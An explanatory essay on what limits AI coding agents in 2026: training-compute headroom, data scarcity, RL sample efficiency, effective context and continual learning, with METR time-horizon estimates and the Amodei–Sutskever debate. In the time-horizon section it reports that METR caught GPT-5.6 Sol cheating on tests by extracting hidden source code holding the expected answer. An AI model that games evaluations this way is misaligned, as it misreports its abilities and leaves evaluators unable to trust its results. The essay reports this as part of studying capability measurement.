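# Compute scaling, reinforcement learning, long context and continual learning as bottlenecks to capable AI agents

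## What coding agents can do in 2026 and what may hold them back

A coding agent is a program that writes software by running a large language model in a loop. The model proposes a command, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers sell such agents. In 2026, the best of them succeed about half the time on tidy, self-contained test problems that would take a skilled programmer two working days.

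An engineer's whole job is longer and messier than that, and researchers disagree about what keeps today's agents from doing it. Some expect more computing power to close the gap. Others think the obstacle is that models learn little from each practice attempt, use long texts unreliably, and stop learning after release.

### How developers build and run an agent

A coding agent is built around a language model, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. The model reads and writes text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens of prose and code through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next token a little better. The model thereby learns programming languages, popular libraries and how people describe bugs. Training compute is the total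 amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer gives the model tasks that a program can check, such as fixing a bug so that a failing test passes. The model makes many attempts, the program scores each one, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct solution, which makes the method convenient for mathematics and code.

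A model's weights stop changing once it is released. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the magazine Transformer, explains that telling a model it did a good job does not change its weights. When Anthropic's model Claude seems to remember someone, software has stored text from earlier chats in a separate database and gives it to the model again.

Any information specific to the job therefore has to come in through the context window, the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens; Transformer estimates that two million is about 25 novels. Models can adapt to what is in the window without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if the window contains three entries in a company's unusual log format, the model will usually write a correct fourth,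 but the adaptation lasts only while the entries remain in the window.

The last component is the harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs the loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. The harness passes the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model outputs an action, such as a search for a function name, and the harness runs it and appends the result. This can go on for hundreds of rounds. If the record outgrows the context window, the harness can replace it with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. Good harnesses may account for a fair share of recent progress. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, credits much of the advance of early 2026 to harnesses, code interpreters and verification tools rather than to larger models.

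### A new engineer and an agent join the same company

A company with five million lines of private code might hire an experienced engineer and, the same morning, give a coding agent access to the repository.

A newly hired engineer and a coding agent both start their first day without having seen any of the company's code. The engineer has ten years of experience elsewhere, and the agent was trained on more public code than anyone could read in a lifetime. The agent may well do better on a small, clearly described bug, because it can search thousands of files and test a fix while the engineer is still setting up a laptop.

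A good senior hire doesn't start by writing code. *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, by the software engineer who blogs as ezyang, lists what they do first: review code, read documents, talk to people, shadow colleagues on call and take on small starter tasks. This gives them the context to decide what a project needs when nobody has spelled it out. For example, a short script may be enough when someone asks for a command-line calculator. But if the company plans to release the calculator to users, leaving out automated tests would be negligent, and the request itself doesn't mention that plan.

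After a week the engineer has a rough map of the system, while the agent has worked through a few dozen sessions, each starting from the same weights. At ten tokens a line, the codebase comes to 50 million tokens, 25 times the size of a two-million-token window, so the agent can only work from a selection. Another obstacle is that models often use a long context reliably only up to some length short of the advertised window, called their effective context. A rule that entered the window 300,000 tokens ago may have no influence on the next edit.

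Suppose both recruits also broke a deployment that week by changing a database in the wrong order. The engineer reads the log, hears from a colleague why the order matters, and never does it again. To get the same lesson into the agent's weights through RL, somebody would have to build a copy of the deployment system, write a scoring program, and let the model fail and succeed there many times. In the simplest version, each run yields a single score, which gives little indication of where in several hundred steps the mistake was. Another obstacle is therefore RL's low sample efficiency, meaning that the model improves little per example or attempt.

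By the sixth month the engineer has shipped features and watched one of them fail under real traffic. As ezyang points out, the only way to learn what pushing a feature to production involves is to push one, however long that takes. After the same six months, the agent still has the weights it came with, or those of a newer model that the developer trained on other people's problems. Its only record of its time at the company is a set of files containing instructions, summaries of old jobs and a warning about the database. Transformer compares this to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

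Notes help, but they contain only what a person or the agent wrote down, and they are useful only if the agent finds the right one when it needs it. The engineer has a broader ability, continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment without serious loss of earlier abilities, whether stored in weights or in external memory. The remaining obstacle is that agents lack this ability or, at best, have it only very unevenly. The obvious remedy is to retrain the weights on the company's code, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new.

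### The time horizon

The best-known measure of how large a job an agent can manage is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. It describes the task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

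METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For the majority of them, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. It then runs the agent six times on each task and reviews suspicious runs for cheating. The last step, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it, is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. One way to write the fitted curve is

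p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model at its horizon is not tossing a coin on every task, though. In an example that METR gives, an agent running GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

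METR (2026) published new estimates for a range of models when it released the suite in January. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports the later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
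|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | none given | The Decoder |

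The January values predate a correction that METR made in March, so the third digit means little, but the growth is still striking. METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while the January data gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks taking 2 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

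Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. People had timed only five of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more; the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. "At least 16 hours" is therefore best read as a lower bound.

The 80% horizon is much shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, though this is a rounded chart value and probably a little high. If we take the 16-hour and 4-hour figures at face value, β is 1, and the same curve would put the 95% horizon at around 50 minutes and the 99% horizon at around 10 minutes. This is only an extrapolation, and METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. But it illustrates Marcus's complaint, since 50% is a low success rate for anyone who wants to hand over work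 without checking it.

Cheating has made the numbers even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the runs with cheating, and METR considers neither figure reliable. In September, METR (2026) took a different approach to testing the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5, choosing five tasks that included a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

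On 20 November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This difference is consistent with how developers train the models, since RL is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

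### From test tasks to real jobs

METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little or no prior knowledge of the project could do in two hours. The time horizon therefore compares an agent with an engineer who has just started. It has little bearing on how the two compare in the sixth month, when the engineer can do the same task in a fraction of the time but the agent has to look everything up again.

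The test tasks are also cleaner than real ones. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of differences: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks need careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark indicates almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because newer models have steadily beaten older ones on it, but the differences do matter. In follow-up work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored holistically instead of automatically.

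The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed more of the company's own research tasks unaided in October than in March. Their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did much better at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, than at writing code for the systems that serve models, where they succeeded 25% of the time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix.

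From these data Naam derives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, and from similar data about 9 minutes at Google. Both are far shorter than the 4 hours on METR's chart. Part of the gap may arise because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers. An expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside the company. The rest of the gap presumably arises because the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks. In both cases, context is a large part of what the agents are missing.

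None of this has visibly slowed the developers so far. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. It saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress in capabilities. However, benchmark scores don't necessarily show whether an agent gets better at a particular job over six months, and expectations differ most on this point. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI quoted in Transformer, expects the field will need some major update to the learning algorithms. Others think long contexts and well-kept notes will substitute for continual learning, because an agent that can reread the right files doesn't need to remember them. Nathan Lambert of the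 Allen Institute for AI expects that developers who simply keep scaling their systems will end up with something indistinguishable from the way people learn.

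## How much further training compute can grow

Lambert's view that scaling will be enough holds only if training compute can still grow a lot, which it probably can for a few years. Published estimates suggest that the largest training runs could grow by another factor of 100 to 400 by around 2030, depending on which model one starts from. In 2024, electric power looked like the first limit developers would hit. As of late 2026, money looks more likely to be the first limit, and a shortage of text may make the extra compute less useful even before developers run short of money.

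### Calculating headroom

Headroom is the factor by which training compute could still grow. Forecasters estimate it by dividing the largest training run they think would be feasible at some later date by the largest run so far. A training run needs electricity, chips, data, fast communication between the chips, and money. Forecasters work out how large a run each of these would allow by itself, and the smallest result is the largest feasible run.

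The largest known run is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5e26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). That figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI. Epoch's best-known forecast is that runs of 2e29 FLOP will be feasible by 2030, which gives headroom of 400. Epoch also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, the number of years t needed to use up the headroom satisfies 5^t = 400, so

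t = ln 400 / ln 5 ≈ 3.7 years

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so runs would reach 2e29 FLOP in early 2029.

The baseline is uncertain because developers publish little about their newest models, and one of them has probably trained a larger model than Grok 4 without disclosing it. Some forecasters think the largest models of 2026 used about 1.3e27 FLOP, roughly what 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform in three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. From there, training compute could grow only about 150-fold before reaching the same ceiling.

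The growth rate matters even more:

| Growth in training compute | Years to 2e29 from 5e26 FLOP | Years to 2e29 from 1.3e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 4.1x a year | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 2.5x a year | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.4x a year | 17.8 | 15.0 |

The 4.1x rate is the average yearly growth in training compute for notable AI models since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). New AI computing capacity worldwide is growing about 2.5x a year, so growth in training compute would slow to roughly that rate if training runs could no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. The rate in the last row is approximately the yearly improvement in computing per dollar, which would be the only source of growth if developers' budgets stayed flat. At that rate, a 400-fold increase over Grok 4 would take until the 2040s.

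Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects training runs of 1e29 FLOP by 2030 and describes this as 1,000 times the compute of today's leading models. The multiple depends on which model is used as the baseline, and relative to Grok 4 it is 200.

Independent forecasters on AI discussion forums reach similar or slightly lower ceilings. One forecaster estimated around the end of 2025 that models trained with 100 to 400 times more compute would replace the best models then deployed between 2029 and 2031. The deployed models had probably used 10 to 25 times the compute of GPT-4, or 2e26 to 5e26 FLOP. The forecast range is therefore very roughly 2e28 to 2e29 FLOP, with Epoch's number at the top.

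### The four limits in Epoch's 2024 forecast

The 2e29 figure dates from August 2024, when Sevilla and colleagues asked in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year. They estimated four limits separately, using the H100 as a unit for counting chips of different speeds:

| Limit | Supply available to one run by 2030 | Largest run it allows |
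|---|---|---|
| Power, across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | up to nine months of training time | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

Epoch found power to be the tightest constraint. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a run of 4e25 FLOP, used 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and networking. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would divide the power requirement by 24, leaving about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

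Epoch projected that US data center capacity would grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company got a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. This is barely enough, and the company would have to spread the run over several sites because a single campus was unlikely to exceed 5 gigawatts.

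Chips were the next constraint. In 2024, the factories that make the silicon had spare capacity, but supply was limited by packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, and by production of the fast memory itself. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch's median projection was that one developer could obtain 100 million.

Latency is a less familiar constraint. A model trains on text in batches, and it has to finish one batch before starting the next because each batch changes the weights. Within a batch, the computation has to pass through the model's layers in order, and at every layer the chips need time to exchange results. Epoch put this time at 110 microseconds or more per layer. Bigger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the extra text teaches the model very little. Latency therefore limits how large a run can be completed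 in nine months, however many chips the developer owns.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts this wall at 2e31 FLOP, and the point where moving data between chips starts to limit scaling at 2e28 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be far below the wall but ten times past the point where data movement may become a problem. Much larger batches might solve that problem, if models can learn efficiently from them.

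### Chips, power and money in 2026

Epoch AI's chip forecast from two years ago looks accurate. Epoch projected that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, so new computing capacity would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. Epoch estimates that it has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023.

Individual sites have grown faster still. Epoch AI found in June that the record for a single data center's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Prometheus held the record at the end of May, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and Meta plans a site with 3.7 million by the start of 2028. If that site spent six months on one run at 40% of peak 8-bit speed, it would perform about 5e28 FLOP, a quarter of the 2030 figure of 2e29. A developer could reach that figure by linking several such sites or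 by waiting for the next generation of sites.

Power capacity has also grown faster than the 2024 projections implied. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. If it reaches 12 gigawatts, it could use half for training, which would match the 6 gigawatts Epoch thought a run of 2e29 FLOP would need. Chips in 2027 won't be as efficient as those Epoch expected for 2030, and companies often miss their construction targets. Still, these numbers give little reason to think power will stop the trend before 2028.

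The leading developers are growing faster than the industry that supplies them, which is the harder problem. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic and xAI brings the total to 20% to 30%. With the labs inside Google and Meta, it is probably still under half. The rest goes to recommendation systems, smaller developers, image and video models and other uses.

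For a while, then, the leaders can outgrow the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. In a simple illustration from Epoch, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that they can't grow faster than the world's supply, and maintaining 4x a year would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centers every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy.

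A single training run starts from a much smaller share, so it has more room to grow. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it is running. If runs grow 4.5x a year and capacity grows 2.3x, as Epoch AI then assumed, the share nearly doubles each year and passes a third in 2029. Epoch's more recent data show capacity growing about 3.3x a year since 2022. If that rate lasted, the share would pass a third several years later. But it can't last long when annual additions to capacity are growing only 2.5x a year.

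Training also competes with paying users for chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, from May, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. *AI in 2030* gives a reason why training could still get enough compute. A developer can often get the same quality from a better-trained model or from one that computes for longer on each question, and at present a tenfold increase in compute for one reduces the compute needed for the other roughly tenfold. A company using 100 units of compute to answer questions and 1 for training could therefore do equally well with 10 for each. This gives it a strong incentive to keep devoting a lot of compute to training, at least while that tradeoff holds.

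Money is therefore the constraint most likely to limit growth first. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which own most of the data centers, was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they need loans, new investors or their savings to cover the difference. AI developers, however, have far more revenue than expected in 2024. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. Its compute spending is growing 4x a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, while OpenAI's is growing 3x a year.

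### When the text runs out

Even with unlimited money, developers need something to train on. A model with N parameters (another word for weights) that reads D tokens in training uses about

C = 6ND

FLOP. For any given C, there is a best balance between a larger model and more text, which researchers express as a number of tokens per parameter, r. Substituting D = rN gives

D = √(rC/6)

The text requirement therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs 10 times the text. The value of the constant r is less certain. It was about 20 in the Chinchilla experiments, the starting point for most later estimates, but Meta measured about 40 for Llama 3.

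Sparse models need more training text than dense ones. In a sparse or "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, say one in 32. The developer gets a large model while using compute only for the active part, which makes sparse designs attractive when compute is scarce. But each block of parameters sees only a fraction of the text, so training them all well plausibly takes more text in total. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay from spring 2025, cites figures from experiments that compared sparse and dense models directly. The best ratio of training text to parameters was about three times higher than for a dense model when one parameter in eight was active, and six times higher with one in 32.

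Starting from Meta's 40, these multiples give the following requirements, in trillions of tokens:

| Training run | All parameters active (r = 40) | One in 8 active (r = 120) | One in 32 active (r = 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4e27 FLOP | 160 | 280 | 400 |
| 5e28 FLOP | 580 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 2e29 FLOP | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,800 |

Epoch estimates that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, though the figure could be from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. Much of this is junk. The largest training sets disclosed by spring 2025 had around 40 trillion tokens, far fewer than even the top row of the table.

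The obvious remedy is to train on the same text more than once. *Slowdown After 2028* relies on experiments from 2023 in which repeating a dataset up to about five times was nearly as good as using five times as much fresh text, and there was still some benefit up to about 15 times. By those figures, training on 40 trillion tokens five times would be nearly as good as training on 200 trillion fresh tokens. But a run of 5e28 FLOP with one parameter in 32 active would require training on 100 trillion tokens 14 times, close to the point where repetition stops helping.

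Those experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and one reply to the essay questions whether they apply to datasets many times larger. A huge dataset already repeats much of its content in different words. It might contain twenty explanations of the Schrödinger equation, for example, and a model that has read ten of them may learn little physics from the rest. The counterargument is that text contains many rare facts, and a model that has mastered the common ones still gains from seeing the rare ones more often. There is also some evidence that selecting better data helps more than using more of it. Training twice on the better half of a dataset gave better results than training once on all of it.

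A forum estimate from mid-2026 puts the largest pretraining run at about 1.3e27 FLOP for a 2026 model and 2e28 for a 2028 model, a 15-fold increase. By 2028, new hardware should also make it practical to serve much sparser models, which would double the gain to a factor of 30. But the 2028 model would need 900 trillion tokens, and the estimate assumes only 200 trillion unique ones. To compensate, the developer would have to train on each token about twice and make the active part of the model about twice the otherwise ideal size. This might reduce the total gain to a factor of 20. The next step, to 2.2e29 FLOP in 2031, looks worse because it brings only 11 times more compute, no further gain from sparsity, and a 15-fold shortage of text.

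Epoch is more optimistic because it counts images and video as well as text. The internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, that adds about 400 trillion tokens. This estimate is uncertain, since Epoch's range for the number of tokens per image or second runs from 2 to 290. It is also unclear how much video would help an agent that writes software.

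Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, seems more relevant to coding. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a developer can generate many programs, run the tests and train on those that pass. Epoch roughly estimates that generating a pretraining dataset this way would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. Reinforcement learning needs even less human text. DeepSeek's R1 model generated trillions of tokens of attempts from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems. *AI in 2030* concludes that human text might run out before 2030 but that data as a whole won't. That seems right for tasks that a program can check, but much less certain for other tasks.

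### The case for a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that cost limits how far training compute can grow. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The data center built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. Computing speed would therefore grow 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year. Computing speed per dollar improves only about 1.4x a year, so the rest of the growth comes from higher spending. Abilene costs perhaps $25 billion, and on the same trend the leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay treats $140 billion as borderline plausible and $770 billion as out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

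If budgets stop growing at that point, compute grows at 1.4x a year. Repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years, until about 2050.

One reply predicts a milder slowdown, based on the supply of chips rather than the budget. Today's growth is the product of faster chips (1.35x a year), more chips (1.65x) and a larger share of them going to each training run (1.5x). When the share stops rising and investment slows, chip production might still grow 1.3x a year and chips might still improve 1.2x, for combined growth of 1.56x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years rather than 22.

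Another reply is that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink if demand weakened, making data centers 30% to 60% cheaper. According to the essay, this can happen only once and would save less than three of the 22 years.

The essay's premise that funding will level off around $140 billion is now its weakest. It predates the quarter in which Anthropic more than tripled its revenue, and a company that sells $100 billion of AI services a year can finance a much larger system than one that depends on investors' expectations. But revenue would have to keep multiplying to delay the slowdown for long, because each further year on the old trend more than doubles the price of the next system.

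A slowdown in compute growth also wouldn't stop progress immediately. Epoch sees no reason to expect a sudden halt in 2029, because constant spending would keep adding chips for years and researchers would keep finding better uses for existing ones. Another participant in the forum discussion expects progress to slow two or three years after compute growth does. Developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems, and the returns to research on a fixed stock of chips diminish only gradually. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

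## Whether more compute would be enough by itself

If developers do get another 100 to 400 times more training compute, their models will almost certainly improve. It is much less clear that they would become able to learn a job over six months, as a newly hired engineer does. People who agree that "scaling works" often disagree about this, because the phrase can mean several things:

- A model's prediction error keeps falling as training compute grows.
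- A model's skill keeps rising on the kinds of task it practises in training.
- A model that trains on enough varied material becomes able to learn unfamiliar work, although nobody designed that ability.

The evidence that more compute reduces prediction error is strong, and the evidence that it improves skill on practised tasks is good. An agent that does an engineer's whole job probably also has to learn unfamiliar work, and the evidence that more compute improves this ability is mixed.

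### How much each gain costs

Researchers call a model's prediction error its loss. To measure it, they give the model text it hasn't trained on and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over n tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to "chocolate". Its loss on that word is the negative natural log of the probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.3 for 10%. The average of these losses over a text is also called log-perplexity.

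Experiments with models of many sizes have found that loss roughly follows a power law in training compute C:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

E is a floor that no model can get below, because text often has several reasonable continuations. Only the second term shrinks with compute, and α sets how fast. The Chinchilla experiments imply an α of about 0.15 for a developer who balances model size and text well. If the reducible part of the loss starts at 0.40, the curve gives:

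| Reducible loss | Total compute needed | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | |
| 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.30 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 23 | 3.4 |
| 0.20 | 102 | 4.4 |

Each row lowers the loss by 0.05, but the compute needed for that rises from about 2.4 times the previous run's to 4.4 times. A 100-fold increase in compute would halve the reducible loss, and a 400-fold increase would cut it by about 59%.

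The formula doesn't show how much a lower loss improves what a model can do. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team that built GPT-4.5 thinks of pretraining as compression. A model can predict unseen text well only if it has found structure in the text, so a small improvement in loss can bring a large change in what the model can do. For example, a model that accurately predicts the next line of a bug fix probably has some representation of what caused the bug.

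### The case that scaling is enough

The best-known argument for scaling comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who set it out in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what developers are now scaling (*Dario Amodei*). Amodei thinks clever techniques matter very little compared with about seven things. These are the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions that keep the arithmetic stable.

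Even on Amodei's view, more compute would not be enough if a developer trained on narrow data. He gives OpenAI's early models as an example. GPT-1 was trained mostly on fiction, and getting better at fiction didn't help it much with other kinds of text. General abilities began to appear with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression it hadn't been taught.

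Amodei expects the same to happen with RL. Developers started with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many other kinds of tasks. He says Anthropic sees scores rise log-linearly with RL training on a wide variety of tasks, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If ten times the training raised a score from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% would take 100 times the original amount.

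Patel objected that developers pay for custom environments where models practise using Slack or a web browser, which a model that could learn on the fly wouldn't need. Amodei replied that these environments are meant to help models generalize, just as pretraining never aimed to show a model every possible sentence. A good test would be whether an agent that has practised on 100 applications learns the next one faster than an agent that has practised on ten. Developers rarely publish such results.

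Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people do. He attributes this to their starting points, since a model begins with random weights and a person begins with a brain shaped by evolution. Pretraining therefore has to provide some of what people get from evolution, as well as some of what they learn over their lives. The model can then pick up the details of a particular job through in-context learning. A million tokens of context is as much text as a person would read in days or weeks. He thinks broad training plus in-context learning may be enough for AI that outperforms experts in most fields, though he isn't certain and expects some gaps.

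He also says that Claude Code customers rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the codebase is a written record of what people on the project have learned. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and little of that is written down. Patel is right about the difference, and it matters within software too. For example, a repository may contain the correct order of steps for a database change, but a colleague may be the only one who remembers why the last change went wrong.

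Lambert expects scaled systems to end up behaving like human learners. An agent that reasoned well over a long enough record of its own work could improve from month to month without changing its weights, and its users would have little reason to care how it improved. But the agent would have to learn from its record about as well as a person learns from experience, and nobody has shown that scale alone produces this ability.

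### The case that something is missing

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, argued the opposite in November 2025. He told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, and that the field is now returning to research with much bigger computers. He thinks 100 times more compute would make models different but would not transform everything, because models generalize far worse than people.

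Sutskever gives the example of a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He finds this hard to reconcile with the same models' scores on difficult tests. To explain it, he compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first. Developers collect every contest problem they can find, generate more, and train on them all. They may also design training tasks that resemble the public tests, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

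Evolution could explain some of the human advantage. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but the vision and movement that driving relies on evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever doesn't think evolution can explain human skill at mathematics or programming, which are far too recent for it to have shaped. If people learn those quickly and reliably too, a better way of learning is the likelier explanation.

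This is a good argument against the strongest form of Amodei's evolution analogy, but scaling might still produce a better way of learning. Sutskever declined to describe the principle he thinks is missing. He also acknowledged that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make compute more important. Both men have commercial reasons for their views. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest competitors, while the business of Amodei's company, Anthropic, depends on the present approach continuing to work.

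Sutskever's position is also milder than the phrase "age of research" suggests. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements and progress won't stall, but something important will still be missing.

Around the end of 2025, one forecaster on an AI discussion forum argued that developers need a much more general form of RL, at least until another large increase in compute arrives around 2029 to 2031. The forecaster's reasoning was that pretraining makes a model moderately good at almost everything, while RL makes it extremely good at whatever it practises. Even a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which is small by the standards of the leading companies, reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad this way. An agent that could do any job would need RL-level skill across the range of tasks that pretraining covers. Based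 on Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the forecaster judged that pretraining with 2026 levels of compute wouldn't make in-context learning good enough to provide this.

The distinction between breadth and strength seems right. The judgement about in-context learning is less well supported, because it is extrapolated from an impression of two models. The larger models of 2026 are the first real test of it.

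### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the return of larger models

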